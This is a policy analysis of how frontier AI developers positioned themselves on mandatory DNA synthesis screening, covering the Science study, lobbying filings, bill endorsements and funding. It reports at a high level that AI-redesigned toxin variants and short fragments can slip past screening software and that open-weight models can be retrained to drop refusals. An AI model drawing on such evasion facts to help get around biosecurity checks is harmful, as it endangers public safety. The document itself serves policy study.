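*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a December 2024 preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that the upgraded tools caught 97 percent of the variants that computer predictions rated more likely to work. The lower figure of 72 percent apparently covers all the variants. The 97 percent figure matters more for safety, since a protein that has lost its function is unlikely to hurt anyone. But it depends on the accuracy of the predictions, and it still means that the tools missed about 3 percent of the more worrying designs.

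The team borrowed its procedure from computer security, where researchers keep a newly found flaw secret until the maker has fixed it. The team worked confidentially for ten months while vendors prepared the upgrades, and published the results in *Science* on 2 October 2025. Researchers who want the sensitive data must apply to IBBIS, an international biosecurity nonprofit, which checks who they are and what they intend to do.

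The study is strong evidence about software but much weaker evidence about the danger of an attack. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* notes that nobody knows whether the variants kept their function. James Diggans, the Twist executive who co-wrote the study, told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. Drew Endy, the Stanford bioengineer, warned that attention to software flaws could distract from secret state weapons programmes, which he considered the larger threat. Endy still signed the June letter, so someone can doubt how much screening can achieve without opposing a mandate.

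### What happened when the team tested fragments

Splitting an order into short pieces also makes screening harder, because each piece gives the software less to recognize. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues tested this in a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (July 2026). They cut 5,505 sequences of concern, most of them AI-designed variants, into about 700,000 fragments between 25 and 200 nucleotides long. They also submitted about 170,000 fragments of harmless sequences to see how often the tools raised false alarms.

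Without further changes, two of the four tools screened fragments as short as roughly 50 nucleotides about as well as whole genes. That exceeded the federal requirement, which was still 200 nucleotides at the time. Of the other two tools, one missed too many dangerous fragments and one flagged too many harmless ones. Newer versions of both did better.

The researchers scored the tools on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means a tool flagged every dangerous sequence and no harmless one, and −1 means it got every case wrong. At 50 nucleotides, the four tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8. A legal duty to screen would therefore give uneven protection if each provider could choose any tool.

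The sample probably makes the tools look better than they are, because the team included a redesigned sequence only if at least three of the four tools had caught it whole in the earlier study. The follow-up therefore measures how well the tools detect fragments of designs they could already recognize, but not fragments of designs they had missed.

Wittmann and colleagues cite laboratory work with harmless proteins which suggests that current AI tools may struggle to design a protein that both works and looks different enough to escape the upgraded screening software. They expect the tools to get better at this, and they want researchers to develop screening that predicts what a sequence does, but no such system is ready for use.

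They think that judging very short fragments reliably would probably require more context, such as the customer's details and the contents of other orders. This strengthens the case for verifying customers and keeping records, both of which the June letter requests. It also makes S. 3741's optional mechanism for sharing suspicious orders look like a more serious weakness.

### The study's advice to governments

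The *Science* study recommends several roles for governments but does not call for a mandate. Integrated DNA Technologies, whose technology director Adam Clore was a co-author, quotes the main policy passage on its website. The roles include "incentivizing adherence to screening best practices, as the U.S. has done recently", presumably a reference to the 2024 framework. The study also recommends that governments fund research on screening methods and regular assessments of how well the tools work.

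Horvitz is no more specific in Microsoft's own publications. In *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, an interview about the study, he lists "regulatory oversight" among the safeguards that should accompany innovation, along with technical advances and informed citizens, but does not say what the rules should cover. His post for Microsoft's research blog, *When AI Meets Biology*, deals mainly with how to publish sensitive findings and does not ask for a screening law.

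Eight months after the *Science* paper appeared, Horvitz did call for a legal duty to screen, in a letter also signed by two of his co-authors, Diggans and Kevin Flyangolts, the chief executive of the screening company Aclid. This need not mean that they changed their minds. The study had 12 authors from companies and nonprofits, who may have settled on advice they could all accept, and someone who favours incentives can also favour a legal duty. Still, in its own publications on the study, Microsoft supports better screening but does not mention requiring every provider to do it.

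The findings support a mandate more strongly than the advice does. The software fix took ten months of work, but it has no effect at a provider that doesn't screen its orders.

The study also shows that a mandate would need to require regular tests against new designs, to expose screening tools that miss them. If a law in 2023 had only required every provider to run screening software, a provider could have complied with a tool that missed more than three-quarters of the redesigned toxins. The tests in S. 3741 partly meet this need.

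### Meta and open models

Wang's signature shows that the person in charge of AI at Meta supports a mandate, but not that Meta has adopted that position as a policy.

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Meta has released many of its leading models as open weights, beginning with its Llama models in 2023. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model independently. People use OpenAI's and Anthropic's main models through the companies' servers, so those companies can block a suspicious request or suspend an account. Meta cannot do either for a copy of Llama on somebody else's computer, and a skilled user can retrain that copy to answer questions it would otherwise refuse.

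Checks on DNA orders don't depend on which model a buyer used, so they are especially valuable as a complement to open models. If a developer discovers that an open model is more dangerous than it thought, it cannot recall the weights people have already downloaded. Regulators can still make the checks stricter by adding sequences to the list that providers must check.

Self-interest could also explain Meta's support. A screening mandate would cost the company nothing and leave it free to publish model weights. Other AI companies would also avoid the costs of a mandate, but Meta would have had more to lose than others from a law restricting open releases. The letter doesn't give individual signatories' reasons, so it doesn't show which consideration mattered to Wang.

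The AI Alliance, a coalition that Meta and IBM launched in 2023, argued in its own submission on the AI Action Plan that open models lower costs for small businesses and increase competition (AI Alliance, 2025). It asked the government not to favour proprietary models when buying AI, and wrote that policymakers "should not adopt export controls on open models". It also wanted the government to keep enough expertise to work with industry on national security risks, and to improve methods for testing models and assessing threats.

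The submission does not mention DNA synthesis or biological weapons. The Alliance states that the document does not represent the views of any particular member, so the omission cannot be attributed to Meta. But in March 2025 a leading coalition for open AI did not offer screening as an answer to worries about misuse. Screening would have been a useful answer, because opponents of limits on publishing models can point to it as a protection that does not restrict the models.

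Several people who work on open AI took that position in 2026. Aviya Skowron, head of policy at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes open models, signed the June letter, as did Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models at Interconnects AI, and Ben Brooks, whose article on "open-source diplomacy" the AI Alliance had cited in its submission. Their signatures show that people can support both open weights and mandatory screening, and are better evidence of this than Wang's because none of the three works for a large AI company.

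### xAI, Amazon, Nvidia and developers abroad

FAI's list of signatories includes nobody from xAI, Amazon, Nvidia, the French developer Mistral or the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The list doesn't show what these companies have said in policy submissions, testimony or safety documents, and their positions on a US screening mandate remain unclear.

FAI does not say whom the organizers of the open letter approached, so some executives may never have been invited to sign. Others may avoid joint letters or have disliked a particular sentence. A missing signature can therefore be misleading. The top executives of Integrated DNA Technologies did not sign, although the company had already endorsed S. 3741.

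Lists of a bill's supporters are just as hard to interpret. No AI developer was on the sponsors' list for S. 3741, so Amazon's and Nvidia's absence doesn't distinguish them from OpenAI or Anthropic. The lack of recorded opposition to AB 1864 is only mild evidence that no large AI company was fighting mandatory screening in California, because companies rarely object formally to a bill that places no duties on them.

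Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, but an endorsement from Anthropic or OpenAI does not commit its investors or reveal their positions. Amazon and Nvidia may also feel less pressure to take a position. Both train AI models, but Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, and Amazon is better known for selling computing power than for its own models. xAI's main AI product is a chatbot, so its absence from the letter is more noticeable, but that absence is no better evidence of the company's view.

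Foreign developers had even less reason to sign the letter, since its proposed law "in the United States" would place no duty on Mistral or DeepSeek. Among the signatories, Hassabis comes closest to representing a leading foreign developer, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though its owner is American.

The table shows the earliest mention and strongest support known for each company. "Unknown" does not mean that a company has been silent or is opposed.

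| Company | First known mention of screening | Strongest known statement | Named bill endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Google DeepMind | June 2026, in the letter that Hassabis and Kohli signed | The two executives' call for a mandate; no known statement by Google itself | None known |
| Microsoft | October 2023, in Wittmann and Horvitz's report on the ricin trial | Suleyman's and Horvitz's call for a mandate; the company's own publications support better screening | None known |
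| Meta | June 2026, in the letter that Wang signed | Wang's call for a mandate; no known statement by Meta itself | None known |
| xAI | Unknown | Unknown; no signatory | None known |
| Amazon | Unknown | Unknown; no signatory | None known |
| Nvidia | Unknown | Unknown; no signatory | None known |
| Mistral | Unknown | Unknown; no signatory | None known |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | Unknown; no signatory | None known |

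## Whether developers lobbied for a mandate

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both endorsed S. 3741, the Senate bill for a screening mandate. OpenAI did so in a LinkedIn post by early June 2026, and Google DeepMind followed in July. OpenAI's policy papers and its September 2026 announcement do not mention the bill. Endorsing a bill takes less effort than lobbying for it, which requires staff time and meetings with lawmakers. There is no sign so far that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or Meta lobbied for a screening bill, though the evidence from their lobbying reports has large gaps.

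### What a lobbying report discloses

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company with its own lobbyists reports on their work every quarter, and outside lobbying firms report separately for each client. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the last three months of 2025, shows how little the form requires. It reports $890,000 in total spending. Under three general headings, it describes the issues in a few words, lists the chambers and agencies contacted, and names four lobbyists. It names no bill, and its whole description under science and technology is "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, privacy".

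The form doesn't show which side a company took or what it spent on each bill, and the total it gives is only approximate. ProPublica, a news organization that runs a database of these reports, explains that filers round to the nearest $10,000 and that some include spending they should have left out, such as the cost of lobbying state governments.

The Act also exempts many ways of influencing Congress. Open letters, published articles and committee testimony don't count as lobbying contacts, so no company had to report the June 2026 letter. Employees who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying don't count as lobbyists, which usually exempts a chief executive. In June 2026 OpenAI confirmed that Altman would meet administration officials and lawmakers of both parties to discuss AI, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government. Altman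 could have pressed for S. 3741 at those meetings without the public learning of it.

Political donations don't appear in the spending totals either. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group backing congressional candidates who favour AI safety rules, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports. The donation was more than six times what the company spent on lobbying in all of 2025, but nothing links it to DNA screening.

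### What the developers' reports contain

The table draws on two full reports, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and on published summaries of others. Those summaries could easily omit a minor bill. The search terms were the four federal bills, "gene synthesis", "nucleic acid" and "biosecurity". A complete search would cover every report since 2023 from the five companies and the firms they hire.

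| Company | Quarter | Total spending | Main issues disclosed | Screening bills or terms | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Q4 2025 | $890,000 | AI, copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity, privacy | None | Full report |
| OpenAI | Q1 2026 | $1.02 million | The same five | None mentioned | Summary |
| OpenAI | Q2 2026 | $1.2 million | Copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity, privacy | None mentioned | Summary |
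| Anthropic | Q1 2026 | $1.56 million | Export controls, AI standards, energy, defence procurement | None | Full report |
| Anthropic | Q2 2026 | $1.97 million | Export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards | None mentioned | Summary |
| Google | Q1 2026 | Unknown | Children's online safety, copyright, chips, workforce training | None mentioned | Summary |
| Google | Q2 2026 | $3.57 million | Unknown | Unknown | Total only |
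| Microsoft | Q1 2026 | Unknown | AI in education, tax, digital trade, software patents | None mentioned | Summary |
| Microsoft | Q2 2026 | $2.69 million | Unknown | Unknown | Total only |
| Meta | Q1 2026 | Unknown | Data privacy, encryption, children's online safety, chips | None mentioned | Summary |
| Meta | Q2 2026 | $5.99 million | Children's online safety, privacy, AI transparency, energy | None mentioned | Summary |
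| Meta | Q3 2026 | $5.9 million | Unknown | Unknown | Total only |

The most informative lobbying report is Anthropic (2026), which covers January to March 2026. S. 3741 was before the Senate in February and March. Anthropic named three bills, on children's online safety, the future of the economy, and export controls, as well as the annual defence bill. It also mentioned the budgets of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Given this level of detail, Anthropic would probably have listed S. 3741 if its staff had worked on it. This isn't certain, because the company also used broad headings such as "Artificial Intelligence and National Security", which could cover a conversation about DNA synthesis screening.

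OpenAI's reports are too vague to support the same inference. The company endorsed S. 3741 in the second quarter of 2026, but Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists only copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy among the issues OpenAI disclosed for that quarter. OpenAI's lobbyists may not have lobbied for the bill, or they may have done so and reported it under the heading of artificial intelligence.

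For earlier years, the evidence on OpenAI comes from tracking sites. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* covers one lobbying engagement and lists four bills, all about AI and all from the same Congress as the Securing Gene Synthesis Act. Legis1, another tracker, adds bills on AI model transparency and digital imitations of people. It also reports payments of $600,000 to the law firm DLA Piper for work on AI safety and $590,000 to Akin Gump for work on AI regulation. None of the bills that the two trackers name concerns DNA, although "AI safety" could include biosecurity.

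Anthropic had no federal lobbyists when Eshoo and Markey introduced their bill in July 2023. It began lobbying in March 2024 and spent $720,000 that year, according to the quarterly totals on Legilist. It spent $3.13 million in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026. A small staff might explain why Anthropic did nothing for the 2023 bill, but by 2026 it had the resources to lobby for S. 3741.

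Google, Microsoft and Meta have spent far more on lobbying, and for far longer. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) describes the subjects they lobbied on early in 2026 and doesn't include DNA synthesis among them. Their totals vary by source. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives $5.3 million for Alphabet and about $3 million for Microsoft in the second quarter, perhaps because it counts more of each corporate group. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, also found that Alphabet paid for 111 lobbyists. If Google didn't lobby on the 2023 bill, a lack of staff can't be the reason.

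The third quarter of 2026 matters most for this question because the House passed H.R. 3029 in July and Pfluger and Houlahan introduced H.R. 10197 in August. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (Project On Government Oversight, 2026) reports that AI companies' lobbying spending rose sharply that quarter. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that the AI labs were lobbying on antitrust. It is still unclear whether any developer's filing for those months names a screening bill.

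ProPublica's *Lobbying by Twist Bioscience Corporation*, which covers a DNA provider, lists the House and Senate versions of the Securing Gene Synthesis Act and shows contacts with NIST, the health department and the White House science office. So a screening bill can appear by name in these reports when a company lobbies on it. But Twist has far more at stake than an AI developer, so its reports are a demanding standard for judging AI developers' reports.

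### Who endorsed the bills

The supporters Cotton and Klobuchar listed when they announced S. 3741 on 4 February 2026 were all biotechnology companies and organizations. Among policy groups, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) commended the bill the next day. ARI endorsed it at its introduction, according to Rocco in *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, and NTI also endorsed it.

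The first known endorsement by an AI developer came about four months later. The June newsletter of the congressional commission on biotechnology (NSCEB, 2026) included a LinkedIn post headed "OpenAI is proud to support" the Cotton–Klobuchar bill (S. 3741). The post is undated in the newsletter, but the newsletter went out in the same week as the joint letter, so OpenAI had endorsed the bill by then. This suggests that OpenAI supported a mandate even though it did not call for one in either of the two policy papers it published that week. The earlier endorsement may also explain why the bill was not among the federal bills that OpenAI announced in September.

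A LinkedIn post is still a modest form of support. A company that wants credit with lawmakers can publish a letter to the committee, explain which provisions it values, and offer amendments. OpenAI's biodefence plan would have been a natural place to do some of this.

Google DeepMind's endorsement came with more explanation of its biological work. On 16 July 2026, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, Google's drug-discovery company, published *Our approach to bioresilience* (Google DeepMind, 2026). The post describes an effort to adapt SynthID, a technology for marking AI-generated material, so that DNA providers could recognize sequences designed by AI. It doesn't name a bill but points to a longer statement of the two companies' approach. In its August newsletter, NSCEB (2026) reported that this approach included endorsements of S. 3741 and four other bills.

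The other four promote biological research and data. They include all three bills that OpenAI endorsed in September, among them the SCALE Biology Act, which would set up a research programme on biological measurement at NIST. Both companies seem to have chosen bills from the commission's programme. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) observes that Google increasingly presents frontier AI as a biosecurity tool, and most of the bills on its list are consistent with that view. S. 3741 is the exception because it would mainly put legal duties on companies that sell DNA.

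Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs endorsed S. 3741, though Google's Washington office may not have taken up the bill. The endorsement goes well beyond Hassabis's and Kohli's signatures on the joint letter because it commits two companies to a named mandate. Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta are not known to have endorsed the bill.

No developer is known to have endorsed the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, H.R. 3029 or H.R. 10197. This means little for H.R. 10197, because its sponsors introduced it on 31 August and PolicySoup's legislative tracker, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, lists no committee work on it.

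### Who testified

The House held a hearing on AI and biotechnology on 17 December 2025, six weeks before S. 3741 was introduced. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025) quotes two witnesses, neither from a frontier AI developer. One, Mr. McKnight, spoke about detecting engineered pathogens in samples from airports and other sites.

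The other, the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu, asked for a mandate. When Representative Russ Fulcher asked what Congress should do about threats from synthetic DNA, Pannu replied that President Trump's May 2025 order had called for legislation to make screening mandatory nationwide, and that Congress could advance it. Pannu (2025) had made the same request in written testimony, recommending a law to govern gene synthesis.

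The committee's release contains excerpts, not a full witness list, so a developer could have testified. AI companies also can't testify unless a committee invites them. The 2023 hearings where Altman and Amodei appeared are better evidence, since neither is known to have asked for checks on DNA orders.

### State bills and trade associations

Anthropic backed California's AB 1864 while legislators could still change it, and OpenAI backed it only after they had passed it. Of the five companies, only OpenAI is known to have backed both a federal and a state mandate by name. Google, Microsoft and Meta have no known position on AB 1864, and no developer has a known position on the New York bill that Alex Bores introduced in January 2025.

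A company can also lobby through a trade association, which files lobbying reports under its own name rather than its members' names. By Issue One's count, TechNet spent $440,000 and NetChoice spent $60,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. Both groups represent technology companies, and their positions on screening are unknown. The position of the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on the safety of advanced models, is also unknown. The Forum is not known to have publicly endorsed a mandate, although an endorsement would have been a simple way for its members to support one together.

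The DNA industry's association, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has been more outspoken than AI developers. ARI notes that the consortium has long called for policies so that companies that screen aren't at a competitive disadvantage to those that don't. Its members would gain directly from such policies, whereas a mandate offers AI developers no comparable advantage over their competitors.

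### The timeline from 2023 to 2026

The timeline includes favourable mentions and technical work as well as support for a mandate.

| Date | Support from developers or their leaders | Events at the time |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | None known | Eshoo and Markey introduce the Securing Gene Synthesis Act |
| 27 October 2023 | Microsoft researchers report on AI-redesigned ricin and DNA screening | President Biden signs the executive order on AI three days later |
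| January 2025 | None known | The Securing Gene Synthesis Act lapses |
| 18 June 2025 | OpenAI mentions stronger screening as a useful defence | Six weeks earlier, President Trump ordered a new screening framework |
| 2 October 2025 | The Microsoft-led study in *Science* recommends incentives for screening | The new framework is two months late |
| 26 January 2026 | Amodei supports a mandate in an essay | Cotton and Klobuchar introduce S. 3741 three days later |
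| Early June 2026 | OpenAI endorses S. 3741 | The joint letter appears the same week |
| 3 June 2026 | Leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta sign the joint letter, with 69 signatories in all | S. 3741 is in committee |
| By 23 June 2026 | Anthropic supports AB 1864 | A California Senate committee considers the bill |
| 16 July 2026 | Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs endorse S. 3741 | The House passes H.R. 3029 four days later |
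| 9 September 2026 | OpenAI endorses AB 1864 | Governor Newsom signs it on 30 September |
| October to early December 2026 | No new act of support known | The White House issues its policy on 5 November |

Every act of support for a legal duty falls between late January and early September 2026.

### Late and cheap, or well timed?

A sceptic could note that the case for mandatory screening was already twenty years old when the developers adopted it. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act spent about eighteen months in Congress without known support from any of them. Backing a mandate also lets an AI company show concern about biological weapons at the DNA providers' expense. The issues in the developers' lobbying reports were copyright, energy, export controls and children's online safety, which suggests that their own interests lay there.

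The developers have a reasonable defence. The evidence that their models could help an attacker was much weaker in 2023 than in mid-2025, and from January 2025 to January 2026 Congress had no mandate bill for them to endorse. The politics were also more favourable by 2026. Mehta and Hopkins describe a rare convergence of bipartisan concern about national security, industry support for binding requirements, and biosecurity incidents. An endorsement from OpenAI was more useful to the bill's sponsors then than it would have been in 2023.

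This defence explains why support grew in 2026 but doesn't fully excuse the earlier silence. Pannu asked Congress for a law in December 2025, when no mandate bill was pending, and the president had asked for one in May. OpenAI and Anthropic could have done the same in their submissions and testimony that year. They also didn't back S. 3741 quickly. ARI and several DNA companies backed it as soon as the sponsors announced it, while OpenAI took about four months and Google DeepMind more than five.

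Anthropic had a specific reason not to prioritize a screening mandate in the second quarter of 2026. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, which took its models offline and set off urgent negotiations, according to Axios. Anthropic's lobbyists met that quarter with officials from Commerce, which would run screening under S. 3741, but the export controls were a more pressing subject. That reason doesn't apply to the four months before June.

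Sceptics are right that AI companies gave up nothing by supporting a mandate. The companies could still sincerely favour one, and no one has produced evidence that any of them worked against it. But support that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence that they consider a mandate a priority. OpenAI's endorsement on LinkedIn shows what it would like Congress to do, but gives little indication of what it would sacrifice to make that happen. Anthropic's backing of AB 1864 during the committee stage is somewhat stronger evidence, because it could have affected the outcome.

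On the available evidence, the developers came to support a mandate late, partly for good reasons, and did little visible lobbying for it, at least through June 2026. Their lobbying reports for the fourth quarter of 2026 are due on 20 January 2027. By then S. 3741 will have lapsed, and its sponsors will need backers for a new version.

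## Whether developers asked for public money or paid themselves

No frontier AI developer appears to have asked Congress for money to run a screening mandate. S. 3741 would give NIST and the rest of the Commerce Department years of new work without authorizing any spending, so they would need that money. OpenAI has invested in biosecurity start-ups, but those companies don't sell DNA screening. The free screening tools and shared standards that small providers would rely on depend largely on charitable donations.

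### What screening costs a provider

Checking customers accounts for most of the cost of screening. In the study that IFP cites, it cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. A typical order for gene-length DNA costs $70 to $210, so for a new customer who orders once, human review would add up to 7 to 20 percent of the price and AI-assisted review to less than 2 percent. Returning customers spread the cost over several orders.

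IFP compares the cheaper check with the $5.60 security fee that US airline passengers pay on each one-way trip, which is about 2 percent of the average domestic fare. The comparison is fair for routine orders from providers that have adopted AI-assisted checks. It is of little use for flagged orders, which still need an expert's time, or for a small company that has to set up the whole process.

Screening also takes a larger share of the price as DNA gets cheaper. The researchers who built poliovirus in 2002 spent $300,000, and the equivalent genetic material now costs less than $1,000.

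Shared credentials could reduce the cost. A scientist who buys from three providers now goes through three separate checks, but would need only one if all three accepted the same credential. Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit funder whose staff wrote IFP's field guide, supports work on a credential that AI platforms could also accept. AI developers would have a use for it. OpenAI, for example, offers its biology models to trusted institutions and has to decide which ones qualify.

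The British analysis that found a benefit of £3.50 for every £1 spent on mandatory screening also put the net benefit at £150 million a year over 20 years. These figures imply a cost of about £60 million a year, shared among industry, government and researchers. That estimate can't be applied directly to the US, where the market is much larger but many big providers already screen.

### What the government would have to pay for

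Under S. 3741, the Commerce Department would have to pay for audits, test orders and help for providers with ambiguous orders, as well as write the rules and the list of sequences. Besides its work on screening methods, NIST would run a "governance sandbox", where researchers could try out new biosecurity tools and ways of regulating them.

S. 3741, the U.S. Senate bill, sets no budget for the duties it creates. Congress normally authorizes a programme to spend up to a set amount, then provides the money in a separate appropriation. It could appropriate money for these duties without an authorization, but NIST would then have no agreed figure to cite when competing with other programmes for funds. The 2023 bill had a clause on collecting fees, but S. 3741 has none, and it doesn't direct the damages that courts award towards the cost of screening.

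A shortage of money would hurt the audits most. The department could still publish its rules and its list, but with few inspections or test orders, it would have to take providers' word that they complied. The 2024 framework worked that way, and according to IFP, later test orders showed that some providers that claimed to screen screened poorly. S. 3741 requires an annual report on how many providers the government has verified, which would at least show any backlog.

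The version of H.R. 3029 prepared for the House floor would authorize $5 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2031, or $25 million in all. The money would come out of funds already authorized for NIST's laboratories, so the bill would not raise the total authorized. It would fund research and voluntary standards, but not enforcement. The Senate has not passed the bill, although fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026.

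It is unclear whether H.R. 10197 authorizes any money. PolicySoup shows no committee activity on the bill, so no committee has yet examined its cost at a hearing.

### The November 2026 policy has no known budget

The shortage already affects the policy for federally funded buyers. NTI notes that NIST's duties under that policy are "subject to the availability of funding". 王 reports that the government gave NIST the job without enough money. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy warned that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time with uncertain funds. It is unclear how much NIST now spends on screening or how many of its staff work on it.

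Congress does not appear to have appropriated money specifically for the policy. In July 2026 the House passed a stopgap bill to fund the government through 4 December (Police Chief Magazine, 2026). The White House issued the policy more than three months later. Stopgap bills usually continue existing programmes at existing rates, so this one was unlikely to provide new money for screening.

No supplier can become certified without a screening system that NIST has verified, so if NIST works slowly, the government will have to postpone the rules or leave laboratories with few places to buy DNA. Mehta and Hopkins report that cuts to staff and budgets recently stalled important biosecurity work at another agency, HHS.

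Kevin Esvelt, who welcomed the policy, expects it to create a huge amount of extra work for biosafety officers at universities too.

### Who asked for the money

The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) did ask for public money for screening, which it put first among its recommendations in its response to the White House's 2025 consultation on the AI Action Plan. It asked the government to fund NIST to study whether AI-generated sequences can get past screening and to develop better methods. It also wanted money for NIST and HHS to continue writing guidelines, and a federal agency or outside partner to verify how well providers screen. EBRC gave no amounts, and its members work in the field that would receive some of the money. But its response shows that a consultation about AI was a suitable place to ask for screening money.

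OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention screening in their responses to the same consultation, although both have asked for public spending on other things. Anthropic asked for more money to enforce chip export controls. OpenAI's biodefence plan of June 2026 asks governments to pay for test facilities, but not for the testing of DNA providers. Google, Microsoft and Meta's positions on funding are less clear, but none is known to have asked for public money for screening.

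The joint letter includes no request for public money either. Its signatories could reasonably reply that a short letter calling for a law need not include a budget, and that anyone who asks for a mandate expects the government to pay for enforcing it. This is a good defence of the letter, but a weaker defence of the companies' own submissions and plans, which were long enough to include requests about electricity, chips and procurement.

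Developers have come closest to requesting public money by endorsing the SCALE Biology Act. OpenAI has endorsed it, and so has Google DeepMind, according to NSCEB. The Act's research programme at NIST could build expertise that the institute would also need for testing screening tools, but OpenAI did not mention screening when it explained its support. No developer is known to have endorsed H.R. 3029, the bill that sets aside money for screening research.

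The sums are small for these companies. In February 2026, Anthropic gave the political group Public First $20 million, which equals four years of the funding in H.R. 3029. Any of the developers could have publicly asked for the bill's funding at almost no expense.

### Charities pay for the shared tools

Secure DNA, a project that scientists and cryptographers from several countries began in 2019, offers free automated screening "thanks to philanthropic support". IFP reports that Secure DNA's software can check fragments as short as 30 nucleotides with few false alarms. A small provider that used it would not have to buy or build its own system for checking sequences, but would still have to check its customers.

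Providers also need to agree on which sequences are dangerous. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC) has been working on this since 2024 and has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk. It started with charitable money and now gets part of its income from industry members' dues. In 2026 it was asking for $162,500 to $539,800 on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, to fund another year of work. NIST will write the official list under the November policy, and the consortium's work would give it a large head start.

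Tools that can catch AI-designed sequences will need money for as long as AI keeps improving. Sentinel Bio has funded Fourth Eon Bio, a company that tries to predict whether a sequence could be dangerous even if it resembles no known pathogen. Sentinel's Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents may make many current screening protocols inadequate unless the protocols' developers patch them. They link this warning to a biosecurity group's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. They also note that new techniques for assembling genomes from short fragments make it unsafe to rely on screening whole genes.

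This is a good argument for AI developers to share the cost. If their models make screening harder, they are creating an expense that charities and DNA companies now bear. But free protein design tools and advances in DNA assembly add to the same expense, and frontier developers are not responsible for all of those. The argument therefore supports asking them to pay part of the cost, perhaps a large part, but not all of it.

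Mehta and Hopkins instead suggest tax incentives for US companies that sell screening services, and a NIST-backed certificate that providers could show to customers. They hope more competition among these services would make compliance cheaper for small providers. The public would still pay part of the cost, through lost tax revenue rather than a grant to NIST.

Modest sums could make a difference because the field is small. IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on DNA synthesis security, and it wants five times as many. In November 2026, Monrad and colleagues still knew of nobody working full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

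### What the developers have paid for

OpenAI's best-known spending on biosecurity is its investment in two companies. In October 2025 Valthos, a start-up that builds software to identify biological threats and update treatments against them, announced that it had raised $30 million from investors including OpenAI. The next month OpenAI led a $15 million funding round for Red Queen Bio, which designs defences against biological threats that AI might make possible. Screening DNA orders is not the main business of either company.

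In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, pledged $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its name for protection against the risks of AI. Screening would fit well under AI resilience, but the pledge did not set aside an amount for it, and it is unclear how much of the money has reached screening bodies.

Microsoft and Google have contributed research. Microsoft's scientists led the study that prompted vendors to upgrade their screening software, and Google DeepMind is adapting SynthID for DNA providers. EBRC had asked the government to have NIST support standards and tools for much the same purpose, so Google is paying for some of the work the consortium wanted publicly funded. Neither company is known to have published its project's cost. It is unclear whether Anthropic, Meta or any other developer has given money to a screening body.

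### Self-interest and sincerity

OpenAI has a financial interest in biodefence through its investments in Valthos and Red Queen Bio. Both start-ups could benefit if governments bought biodefence technology faster, as OpenAI's June 2026 plan urged. The conflict of interest is much weaker for the screening mandate, because a law requiring DNA providers to check their orders would not oblige anyone to buy what these start-ups make. A stake in a company such as Aclid, which sells screening services and whose chief executive signed the June letter, would create a stronger conflict, but no developer is known to hold one.

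A kinder reading is that OpenAI believes society's defences are too weak and is paying to build them. Wojciech Zaremba, who leads the OpenAI Foundation's work on AI resilience, and Jacob Trefethen, who leads its work on life sciences, both signed the letter asking Congress to require screening. If the foundation funded screening, that would be consistent with their request, and a grant would bring them no obvious profit.

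Those who invested in the start-ups may have wanted both a safer world and a return. A gift to a free screening tool or a standards body would be better evidence that a developer considers screening a priority. The gift would not need to be large. The most that the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium requested for a year's work was less than half of what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026.

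## Whether a screening mandate adds to rules on AI models or replaces them

A screening mandate would place duties on companies that sell DNA and none on companies that train AI models, so people can support a mandate for different reasons. Some want to control materials because they think nobody can contain the knowledge in AI models. Others want to control both materials and models because either control can fail. Critics suspect that AI developers favor a mandate because it regulates other companies. That suspicion doesn't fit Anthropic well, and it fits OpenAI only before 2026. Too little is known about the current views of Google, Microsoft and Meta on AI rules to say whether it fits them.

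### Controlling materials because knowledge spreads

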